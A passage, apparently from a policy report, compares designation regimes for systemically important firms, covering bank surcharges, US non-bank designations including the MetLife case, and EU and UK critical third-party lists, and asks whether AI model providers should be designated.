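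The calculated surcharge depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. JPMorgan had a score of 473 at the time. Its surcharge came out at 2.5% to 3.2% with a reference score of 130, 4.2% to 5.5% with the highest-scoring American bank outside the list as the reference, and 9.6% to 12.4% with a bank that had $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve chose 130 partly because it matched the international cutoff.

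The data on very large losses are also weak. Few banks have suffered losses large enough to destroy a giant bank. The data may understate the risk, because government rescues prevented some large losses and banks that failed dropped out of the sample. They may also overstate it, because reforms since the crisis should have made large losses less likely. The Federal Reserve assumed that these biases roughly cancelled out. It also considered other ways to set the surcharge, including a cost-benefit analysis, but its staff acknowledged that all of them are "highly sensitive to a range of assumptions".

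For AI companies, there is no agreed equivalent of either the probability of failure or the damage it would cause. Regulators would first have to decide whether "failure" means bankruptcy, a long outage or a faulty update that nobody notices for a month. They would then need evidence that a particular duty makes such a failure less likely. Bank supervisors could estimate the effect of capital from 27 years of losses, but nobody has comparable data on how much a given amount of safety testing reduces the chance of a serious fault.

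### Disputes over the American formula

American regulators calculate a second score, which replaces substitutability with a bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding. Such funding comes largely from big investors, who can withdraw it quickly in a panic. The bank must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel rules.

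Part of this gap comes from how regulators wrote the second formula. It multiplies most of a bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with a world total, so that a bank can predict its score without knowing what its rivals will do. But this means inflation and economic growth also raise the score. The Federal Reserve calculates in *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) that the second scores of the eight listed American banks rose by 18% in total between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their first scores fell by 3%. In March 2026 it proposed dividing most of the fixed numbers by 1.2 and adjusting them each year for economic growth. On 1 December it was preparing to finalise its changes, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

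Banks on the list do not always want the same changes. The Federal Reserve had also proposed measuring short-term funding as an absolute amount instead of relative to a bank's risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported this, while JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns. A regulator who designated AI companies by formula could expect similar arguments, because any change in what the formula measures would shift costs between companies.

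### Planning for a failure

Capital makes a large bank less likely to fail, and the other half of the regime tries to make failure less damaging, so that a government can let such a bank fail without repeating the 2008 crisis.

Each listed bank needs a resolution plan, often called a living will. The plan identifies the services that must continue, such as payments, and sets out how the authorities could restructure or close the rest. Long before any crisis, the bank may have to simplify its legal structure, or make sure that a subsidiary could still use the group's computers if the parent company failed. In 2016 the two American agencies that review living wills jointly rejected those of five of the eight listed American banks and told the five to correct the faults.

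Someone still has to bear a failing bank's losses, so in 2015 the FSB published a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which consists of capital and of bonds that the authorities can write off or turn into shares. The minimum is 18% of risk-weighted assets, or €144 billion for the invented bank, with a second minimum based on total exposures. Suppose the bank has €90 billion of equity and loses all of it. Over a weekend, the authorities could cancel the old shares and convert €80 billion of bonds into new shares. The bondholders would then own the bank, which would open on Monday with €80 billion of equity. Depositors would lose nothing, and the state would not have to buy shares.

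The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the largest American banks, argues that this debt should lower the surcharge. It assumes that loss-absorbing debt reduces a listed bank's probability of failure by 30% and the damage from a failure by 10%, which together would cut the expected loss by 37%. Under the Federal Reserve's formula, that would justify a surcharge about one percentage point lower. The logic is sound if the two percentages are right. But the debt reduces the damage only if the authorities are willing to impose losses on bondholders during a crisis, and lenders have reason to doubt that they will.

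### Whether lenders stopped expecting a rescue

An implicit guarantee is visible only through its effect on prices. If lenders charge the invented bank 2.4% but would charge 3% if they expected no rescue, the difference saves the bank €3 billion a year on €500 billion of debt. Nobody can observe the 3%, so researchers have to estimate it.

Ueda and Weder di Mauro (2013), in *Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, used credit ratings to value expected state support, since rating agencies sometimes publish a bank's rating both with and without it. They estimated that this support lowered banks' borrowing costs by 0.6 percentage points at the end of 2007 and 0.8 points two years later, so the crisis had strengthened the guarantee.

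Later evidence suggests that large banks' borrowing advantage declined. *Large Bank Holding Companies* (US Government Accountability Office, 2014) used 42 statistical models to compare the bond costs of larger and smaller American banks. All 42 showed lower costs for the larger banks in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed higher costs for them from 2011 to 2013. This is weaker evidence of a lasting decline than it seems. The prospect of a rescue is worth little to lenders in calm years, when they do not expect the bank to fail, so the advantage may return in the next panic.

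In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) compare what large American banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman's collapse, when the banks were about equally close to insolvency. After the collapse, the listed banks paid much more for the same level of risk, and the researchers infer that creditors thought a bailout had become far less likely. This result depends on measuring closeness to insolvency correctly. If investors also learned in 2008 that banks were riskier than they appeared, some of the increase reflects that discovery rather than lower expectations of a bailout.

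*Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) studies living wills by comparing each affected bank with a weighted combination of unaffected banks that had previously followed a similar path. The living-will requirement raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, and by more at the most systemically important banks. The paper interprets the increase as a loss of implicit subsidy, although investors might also have been reacting to the cost of complying.

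Publishing a list of important banks could suggest to investors which ones the state will save. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) tested this in *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking* by following the share prices of the world's 300 largest banks around 12 announcements about the new regime. News of the rules lowered the value of the banks subject to them, but officially naming those banks raised it, offsetting part of the loss. Shareholders seem to have treated designation as both a burden and a mild reassurance. If a regulator published a list of critical AI companies without imposing costly duties, it might only reassure their investors.

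The FSB reviewed the whole programme in its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021). It concluded that large banks had become more resilient and easier to resolve, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. It also found that obstacles to resolution remained and that states had continued to support some failing banks. The FSB was judging its own reforms, and no researcher can fully separate their effects from those of other banking rules and very low interest rates in the same decade.

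### How banks responded to the formula

The surcharge should also give banks a reason to become less systemically important. Migueis and Peirce (2025), in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, found only weak evidence of this effect in the activities of listed banks, and most of that evidence did not hold up when they changed the statistical method.

Banks can respond more cheaply because supervisors have measured many of the indicators on a single day, 31 December. Suppose the invented bank's score has risen to 335 during the year. To remain in bucket 2, it needs a score of 329 or less on that day. It could get there by cutting its derivatives by an amount equal to 0.9% of the sample's total, perhaps by agreeing with other banks to cancel contracts that offset each other. The bank would avoid €4 billion of extra capital, and it could write new contracts in January.

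In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in European data that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year, and did so more when they had more to gain from a lower score. These reductions weaken the surcharge and may also make some services harder for customers to get in late December. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would replace several year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values. It would also narrow the bands of the second American score, so a bank would gain less by staying just below a threshold.

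### Credit Suisse

In March 2023 Credit Suisse became the first bank on the list to come close to collapse since the FSB introduced the regime. It was in bucket 1. At the end of 2022 its common equity was 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement. But years of scandals and losses had worn away customers' trust, and they withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022. Withdrawals accelerated again in March, after several American banks failed.

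The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan and enough loss-absorbing bonds to carry it out. Instead, they arranged over a weekend for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered very large emergency loans, some with a state guarantee, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The FSB concluded in a review later that year that resolution had been a workable alternative.

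Some investors did lose money. The takeover price was less than half the shares' value on the Friday before. The regulator also wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds that banks issue to absorb losses early. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that this write-off was unlawful, and the regulator said it would appeal. UBS gave up the government's loss guarantee in August 2023 without having used it, so the rescue cost taxpayers far less than those of 2008.

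But the holders of Credit Suisse's ordinary loss-absorbing bonds lost nothing, although the resolution plan would have turned those bonds into shares. The reforms had given the authorities a way to impose losses on these creditors, but they chose a merger with public support instead. The implicit guarantee therefore survived in a narrower form. A lender to another listed bank could reasonably conclude that shareholders and holders of the riskiest bonds would lose money in a failure, while everyone else would still have a good chance of rescue.

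The surcharge was also poorly suited to Credit Suisse's problem. Regulators had calibrated it against losses on past business, but customers lost confidence in the bank while it still had capital. The merger then left Switzerland with a single global bank, UBS, which is now in bucket 2. If UBS got into similar trouble, no other Swiss bank would be large enough to buy it.

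## US insurers and lenders: designation contested and withdrawn

Bank regulators recalculate their list every year. The United States also designated four large financial companies that were not banks, but it had removed all four by 2018 and has named none since. The case for designating such companies came from 2008, when the government rescued AIG, an insurance group that no single regulator had effectively supervised as a whole.

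### The Council's power

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council's purposes, listed in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, include ending implicit guarantees for large financial companies. The Council can place a non-bank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree. The company then faces stricter rules, such as those on capital, access to cash and planning for its own failure.

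The Council may use either of two tests. The distress test is whether serious financial trouble at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second, which might be called the business test, is whether the size, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could do so, even if the company is financially healthy.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can use its designation power only on financial companies. To qualify, a company must get at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities or have at least 85% of its assets related to them, as Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) explains in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The Council may study risks that begin outside finance, but it could not designate an ordinary cloud company or AI developer this way, however many banks depended on it.

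In guidance published in 2012, the Council described three channels through which a company's distress could spread:

- Exposure: the company's lenders, investors and trading partners lose money that it owes them.
- Asset liquidation: the company sells assets in a hurry, and the fall in prices hurts others that hold similar assets.
- Critical function or service: the company stops providing something that its customers cannot readily replace.

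The critical-service channel is the closest match for a cloud or model provider. Asset liquidation most resembles interaction harm, since a hurried sale can hurt firms that have never dealt with the seller, but the Council assumed the trouble would start at one company there too.

### Four companies join the list and leave it

The Council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013. Both had agreed not to contest designation, while the insurer Prudential said it would, according to Treasury & Risk's *AIG and GE Capital Are Systemically Important* (2013). The Council designated Prudential anyway that September. In December 2014 it voted nine to one to designate another insurer, MetLife. By then the Council had been considering MetLife for 17 months, its staff had met the company's representatives 12 times, and MetLife had submitted more than 21,000 pages.

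GE Capital was the lending arm of General Electric, the manufacturer. It relied heavily on short-term borrowing that it had to keep renewing, and in 2008 it needed government guarantees to keep borrowing. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. GE Capital more than halved its assets, gave up its American bank deposits and cut its short-term borrowing. The Council removed the designation in June 2016. The sale was not due to designation alone, because General Electric also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing for commercial reasons.

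GE Capital had left the list by changing its business. AIG had also shrunk considerably by September 2017, when a two-thirds majority of the Council voted to release it. Prudential had not shrunk in this way, and the Council released it in October 2018 largely because it had changed its assessment of how the company's distress might spread. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said a detailed analysis had found no significant risk, The National Law Review reports. Braun (2021) links Prudential's removal to the Council's change of approach under the first Trump administration. Business-law scholar Kress argued that the decision was unlawful.

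### Why MetLife won

MetLife sued, arguing first that it was not eligible for designation because more than 30% of its assets were abroad and foreign insurance did not count as a financial activity. Judge Collyer rejected this argument but cancelled the designation in March 2016 because of how the Council had made its decision.

One problem, Collyer held, was that the Council had departed from its 2012 guidance on assessing a company's vulnerability to distress. The guidance sorted the evidence into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability were meant to show how much damage the company's distress could do. Its borrowing, its ability to meet sudden demands for cash and its existing supervision were meant to show how vulnerable it was to distress. When the Council assessed MetLife, it used all six categories to examine the damage and declined to estimate how likely distress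 was. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons, but the Council insisted that it had changed nothing.

The Council also had not shown how large the losses would be. Its guidance defined a threat to stability as a disruption severe enough to cause "significant damage" to the broader economy. In its decision, the Council added up the amounts that other firms had at stake and noted, for example, that the holders of $30.6 billion in securities backed by MetLife contracts "could sustain losses". It did not estimate how much they would lose or which of them would be in financial trouble as a result. MetLife wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which lenders could seize if MetLife did not pay. The Council replied that lenders would sell those assets and push down prices. That is plausible, but as Collyer pointed out, the Council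 had not quantified either effect.

Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Dodd-Frank does not mention this cost, but its list of ten factors is followed by any other "risk-related" factors that the Council considers "appropriate". In 2015 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about power plants, that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate and necessary" could not ignore cost. Collyer applied the same reasoning to "appropriate" in Dodd-Frank. She also considered cost risk-related, because billions of dollars in regulatory costs might make MetLife more likely to get into financial trouble.

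The Council could have fixed the faults Collyer found on vulnerability and losses by rewriting its guidance, because on those points she was holding it to promises it had made there. Her ruling on cost goes further because it interprets the Act itself.

Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, objected that the court had imposed requirements Congress never enacted. The statute's wording gives him some support, because the test is whether distress "could" threaten stability, which assumes that distress has occurred. The Council argued that requiring it to estimate the probability of distress would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Before 2008, few people would have thought AIG likely to collapse. On cost, the Council noted that other parts of Dodd-Frank expressly require a cost-benefit analysis and this part does not. The Federal Reserve had also not yet written its rules for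 insurers, so nobody knew what they would cost. Collyer answered that the Council had called cost irrelevant, not postponed the question. This is the less convincing part of her ruling, because the main rules that follow designation, such as capital requirements, normally make a company safer even when they reduce its profits.

When regulators have to weigh costs, the decision to designate a company depends on its likelihood of distress, which is the number they are least able to estimate. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $500 million a year. If the chance without designation is 1 in 100 each year, designation prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year and is worthwhile. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected saving is only $250 million a year, so regulators would not designate the company.

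The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under a new administration, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. Her reasoning has still influenced the Council. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects her ruling to the cost and likelihood tests in the Council's latest proposal.

### Regulating companies or activities

The Council had already begun to look for an alternative to naming companies before the MetLife case. In 2014 it reviewed asset managers and focused on "industry-wide products and activities". *AIG, GE Capital Systemic Risk Designations Renewed* (Insurance Journal, 2014) cites a source who said the Council was unlikely to designate any of the firms.

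Activity rules cover small companies as well as large ones, so business has less reason to move from designated companies to undesignated rivals. Regulators also avoid publishing a list that investors might read as a promise of rescue. If a thousand funds with similar holdings could all sell at once, a rule for all of them makes more sense than trying to identify the most important one.

But some dangers arise when one company combines several activities. By 2008 one part of AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, while another had invested in such securities with cash that it owed to borrowers of its shares and bonds. Both needed large sums at the same time. Separate rules for derivatives and securities lending could each have seemed adequate without addressing the danger of one group doing both.

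The Council can recommend rules for an activity, but other agencies have to adopt them. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* notes that the Council's main rulemaking power is limited to designation. If the Council promises to try activity rules first, it depends on agencies that may disagree with it or lack the necessary powers.

### The guidance changes with each administration

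The Act's two tests have stayed the same since 2010, but the Council has repeatedly changed how it intends to apply them.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must try activity rules first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimates the likelihood of distress | Disputed in the MetLife case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighs costs against benefits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" finance's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

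The Council adopted the 2019 version under President Trump and reversed it under President Biden. In 2023 it reasoned that a cost-benefit test would not be useful because nobody could reliably estimate the likelihood or timing of a financial crisis. The reversal made designation formally easier, but the Council still designated no firms.

In 2025 the second Trump administration began to reverse the policy again. Mondo Visione's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council to Meet September 10* (2025) reproduces the agenda for the Council's September meeting, which included votes to end two committees on climate-related financial risk. By December the Council had a working group on AI, and Treasury staff briefed members on possible changes to the designation guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury (2025). The FSOC (2025) minutes describe the Council's wider programme as "pro-growth".

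On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose new guidance. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) largely restores the 2019 version but goes further in some respects. The Council would treat obstacles to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as possible risks to stability. If it found a dangerous activity, it could write to the responsible agency and request a written reply by a set date. Before designating a company, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger.

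At its July meeting, the Council reviewed public comments and was still working to finalise the guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). It also heard from its AI working group. The official account of its next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), records that the Council approved a budget on 29 September but records no vote on the guidance.

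### What a regulator would have to prove about an AI hub

Suppose Congress extended the Council's power to AI providers, and the Council wanted to designate one whose model 2,000 lenders use to approve loans. Under the distress test, the Council would focus on the provider's finances, but a profitable provider can still release a faulty update. The business test fits better because it does not require financial trouble. But the Council relied on the distress test for all four of its designations, so the courts have never decided what evidence the business test requires.

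The number of lenders using a model would not be enough to justify designating its provider. If 1,700 of them could move to another model within a day, the provider would want the Council to exclude them, just as MetLife wanted its collateral subtracted. The Council might answer that the other model could not handle 1,700 new customers at once. After the MetLife ruling, the Council would be wise to support that answer with an estimate. It could ask a sample of lenders to practise switching, which is far easier than predicting a financial crisis.

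Legislators could settle other disputes in advance. They could base designation only on the damage a failure would do, as the Basel Committee does when it scores banks, and say whether the regulator must consider the cost to the company. Otherwise, a court may decide these questions after the regulator has spent years on its first case. If a review took 17 months, as the Council's review of MetLife did, an AI provider might replace the model under review before the final vote.

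### Leaving the list

GE Capital's exit suggests that a company should be able to end its designation by changing its structure, since the prospect of release gives it a reason to become less dangerous. But the regulator has to check where the risk went. Wells Fargo, a bank the Federal Reserve already supervised, bought some of GE Capital's loans, so those loans remained under supervision.

An AI provider could move its model business into a new company without making any lender less dependent on the model. It could also publish the model's weights and close its own service. An outage at the provider would then no longer stop the lenders, but they might all keep running the same model and rejecting the same applicants. Release from designation should therefore depend on whether customers rely less on the product, and any company that takes over the product should take on the provider's duties.

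### When nobody is on the list

If no companies are designated, that could be a sign of success. The law professors Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring have argued that the threat of designation can itself discourage companies from becoming dangerous. But the threat has to be credible, and American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the Council has designated no company in over a decade.

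Congress never repealed the power to designate companies. It fell out of use because each designation requires a long investigation, two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of a Treasury Secretary who may oppose designation altogether. Disuse also makes the power harder to revive, because the 2026 proposal would require the Council to show that the benefits of the Federal Reserve's rules justify their costs. Without designated companies, the Federal Reserve gains no experience of supervising them and collects no evidence of whether those rules work.

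The bank list is more durable because a bank that reaches the threshold joins it unless supervisors justify an exception, whereas the Council needs a new majority for each company. A law on AI hubs could likewise make designation automatic above a threshold and let a company seek release by showing that its customers can readily replace it. Some easily replaceable companies would face unnecessary duties while they sought release, but an official who disliked the regime could not empty the list by doing nothing.

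## Cloud and data suppliers to the financial sector

The American Council cannot designate cloud companies, but the EU and the UK have passed laws to cover them and other technology suppliers to the financial sector. Because these laws aim to keep services running, they are the nearest precedent for designating an AI company. They do not require suppliers to hold extra capital.

### How the EU chose 19 suppliers

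The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Each must keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). The register lists the supplier, the service and the part of the business that depends on it, and shows whether that part is critical or important. It also covers subcontractors whose work underpins a critical function.

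Officials can combine the registers to see how many firms depend on the same supplier. Suppose 300 insurers buy claims software from 40 vendors, none of which looks especially important. The combined registers might show that 35 of the vendors rent computers from one cloud company, and that a failure there could stop claims processing at most of the insurers.

Three EU bodies use this data: the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, a law firm's summary, lists the four criteria they apply:

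- how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect the financial system
- how important the financial firms that rely on it are
- how concentrated reliance on it is in banking, insurance and pensions, and securities
- how easily those firms could replace it.

The criteria for designating suppliers as critical resemble the Basel Committee's interconnectedness and substitutability criteria for banks, but they leave more to judgement than the Committee's bank score does. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a supplier that the authorities assess as critical can object in writing before they decide whether to designate it.

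The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies:

- Cloud computing: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.
- IT services and business software: Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services.
- Networks and data centres: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange.
- Financial data and software: Bloomberg, FIS and the data arm of the London Stock Exchange Group.

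Morgan Lewis observes that some companies missing from the list could arguably meet the criteria too. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, was not on the list, but a fault there made many sites around the world unreachable on the day the list came out.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect the supplier, and fine it for refusing. The fine can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €73 billion, that is up to €2 million a day.

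The authority has less power to make a supplier fix a weakness. It can only recommend a remedy, and a supplier that disagrees must explain why. The authority can then make the refusal public. As a last resort, supervisors can order financial firms to suspend the service or end their contracts. That threat is weakest against the most critical suppliers, because cutting hundreds of banks off from their cloud provider would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

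Most of the large cloud companies are American. DORA requires a designated supplier from outside the EU to have a subsidiary there, which gives the authorities a local entity to deal with. But an American supplier's engineers and decision-makers may remain in the United States. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU control over cloud providers could still be limited.

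### The UK's shorter list

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties". A supplier qualifies if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how heavily essential financial activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* describes a procedure in which a financial regulator usually recommends a supplier, the supplier has three months to respond, and the Treasury decides within another three. That is much quicker than the 17 months the American Council spent on MetLife. But the Treasury designated nobody for 18 months after the regime came into force in January 2025, and a short procedure does not help much if the government is slow to begin it.

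The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added five more companies (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Bloomberg supplies market data, Bottomline and Form3 process payments, and Broadridge handles much of the administration that follows a trade. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, also sells Aladdin, a system other investors use to manage their portfolios.

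Katten's *UK HMT publishes policy paper on its approach to designation* explains that the Treasury designates a legal entity rather than a service. Regulators, however, oversee only the systemic services that the entity provides to the financial sector. They can therefore question BlackRock about the reliability of a technology platform, but the designation gives them no new power over the funds the company manages. American regulators reviewing asset managers in 2014 had to ask whether a whole company was dangerous, a question the UK could avoid by regulating one part of the business.

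The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the nine companies. Unlike the EU authorities, they can make binding rules for suppliers, as the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* notes. The rules cover, among other things, how a supplier manages system changes, maps what its services depend on, handles incidents and ends a service in an orderly way. Suppliers must also test themselves against difficult scenarios, assess their own compliance and report serious incidents in stages to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Regulators can also require a review by an outside expert.

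Financial firms remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and preparing for a failure. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes a letter in which the Treasury told Parliament that designation implies no judgement on the "quality, security or reliability" of a service. The Treasury had good reason to say this, because a bank may read a list of important suppliers as a certificate of safety, just as investors may read a list of important banks as a promise of rescue. Morgan Lewis expects suppliers to encourage this reading by arguing that official oversight should itself reassure customers who want their own controls.

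### CrowdStrike and AWS

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

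The most useful duty here would have been to release updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. Individual banks could have done little on the day, because updates of this type reached their computers automatically.

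The UK's rules on managing changes would fit this failure well, but CrowdStrike is not on the UK list and was not among the EU's 19, possibly because several companies sell similar security software. A bank can replace CrowdStrike over a few months, but not during an outage that stops its computers from starting. A regulator that measures substitutability therefore has to decide how much time to allow for the switch.

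The AWS failure of 20 October 2025 began in a group of data centres in Virginia, where programs maintain the address records that other computers need to find AWS's services. By the company's account, a delayed program overwrote a newer set of records with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving a widely used database service with no address. AWS restored that service within three hours, but its other services were affected for most of the day. In the UK, Lloyds and Halifax were among the banks that suffered outages, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*.

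This failure, like the one involving the two booksellers' pricing programs, arose from the interaction of two programs that were each doing their normal job. Unlike the booksellers, AWS ran both programs, so it could find the cause and correct it. A duty on a hub can therefore cover harm caused by interacting systems when they all belong to the hub.

A duty to map dependencies might have helped. Staged releases would not have, because the weakness was already in the system. As with the pharmacies, the supplier and its customers can each take a precaution that the other cannot. A British bank that rents AWS computers in London may not know that some of the functions it needs run in Virginia, and AWS is far better placed to find out. Once the bank knows, it has to decide which services justify the cost of a second system elsewhere.

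Both failures were expensive, but neither brought down a bank or set off a financial panic. Most technical failures in finance also begin inside financial firms. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributes about a third of them to outside suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). This count gives a fault at one small insurer the same weight as a fault at a cloud company, so it probably understates the importance of common suppliers. Still, it suggests that overseeing those suppliers can prevent only a minority of incidents.

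### Whether AI companies belong on the lists

No company whose main business is developing AI models was on the EU's first list or is among the UK's nine. Such companies are covered only indirectly, through their cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft make their own models and also sell other developers' models. One bank can use Anthropic's Claude through AWS while another buys it directly from Anthropic. Both banks depend on the same model, but only the first gets it from a designated supplier. Even then, the authorities oversee the model service only if they count it among the systemic services.

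Designating the cloud company also fails to cover some faults in the models it hosts. Suppose 200 banks use one model to screen payments for fraud, and a new version blocks 5% of genuine payments. The cloud service is still working, so its operator has no outage to report. The operator could keep the previous version available, but only the developer can correct the new one. If the authorities want somebody to test new versions before release and warn all 200 banks at once, they have to give that duty to the developer.

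It is less clear whether the law would treat a service that runs normally but gives bad answers as a "failure or disruption". Regulators wrote these regimes with outages and cyberattacks in mind. A model could give many investors the same poor advice without ever going offline, and resilience rules would do little about it.

Parliament's Treasury Committee has pressed the question for more than a year. In September 2025 it wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK Treasury Committee challenges industry giants over AI for financial services roles*. The largest providers replied that they expected to be designated and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller providers, and some that do not focus on finance, did not expect designation, according to Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*.

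In January 2026 the committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated, but the Treasury has so far acted only on the cloud providers. After the July designations, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said only that there "may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, a milder position than the committee took in January.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) told the Treasury Committee that the Treasury could legally designate a provider of AI services if a failure of those services would threaten financial stability. It is unclear whether any provider has reached that point. Breeden said that financial firms did not yet appear to be using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly. By late November, the Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Report*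 (2026) that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

The best evidence on how much firms depend on outside AI comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). Firms reported their AI systems and rated how much each one mattered to the business. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Their share of all AI systems rose from 33% to 39%.

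Only about 7% of the reported systems, or about 70 in every 1,000, had high materiality, and outside suppliers provided about 37 of those 70. But firms reported more high-materiality systems than in 2024, so the number from outside suppliers must have risen by more than half.

These figures need some care because about 100 firms completed the survey, they rated their own systems, and ten of them accounted for 43% of all the systems reported. A system from an outside supplier may also not depend on the well-known AI developers at all, since many vendors train smaller models for a single task. The 53% therefore measures dependence on outside suppliers in general, not on hubs specifically.

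In the 2026 survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). In the 2024 survey, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of those named, while the top three model providers accounted for only 44%, as CMS's *BoE/FCA* records. In 2024, at least, the case for designating cloud companies was much stronger than for model developers.

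凤凰网 reports that 80% of the surveyed firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. If a model became unavailable now, most firms would probably work more slowly for a while, and they could often switch to a rival. But switching will become harder as firms build their procedures around one model and let it act with less supervision.

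For now, regulators have a stronger case for collecting information on AI developers than for designating them. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank is asking eurozone banks to map where they use AI, including through outside suppliers. In the UK, new rules on reporting incidents and outside suppliers take effect on 18 March 2027, and HSF Kramer expects them to help regulators identify future candidates for designation.

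This information will be limited by what firms know about their suppliers. In the Bank and FCA survey, 77% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% said the same of third-party systems, and 81% relied on their vendors' assurances and contracts. A bank that buys a fraud-detection product may not know which company's model is inside it. Unless vendors have to disclose this, 200 banks could depend on one developer without its name appearing in any of their registers.

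## Large platforms and ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

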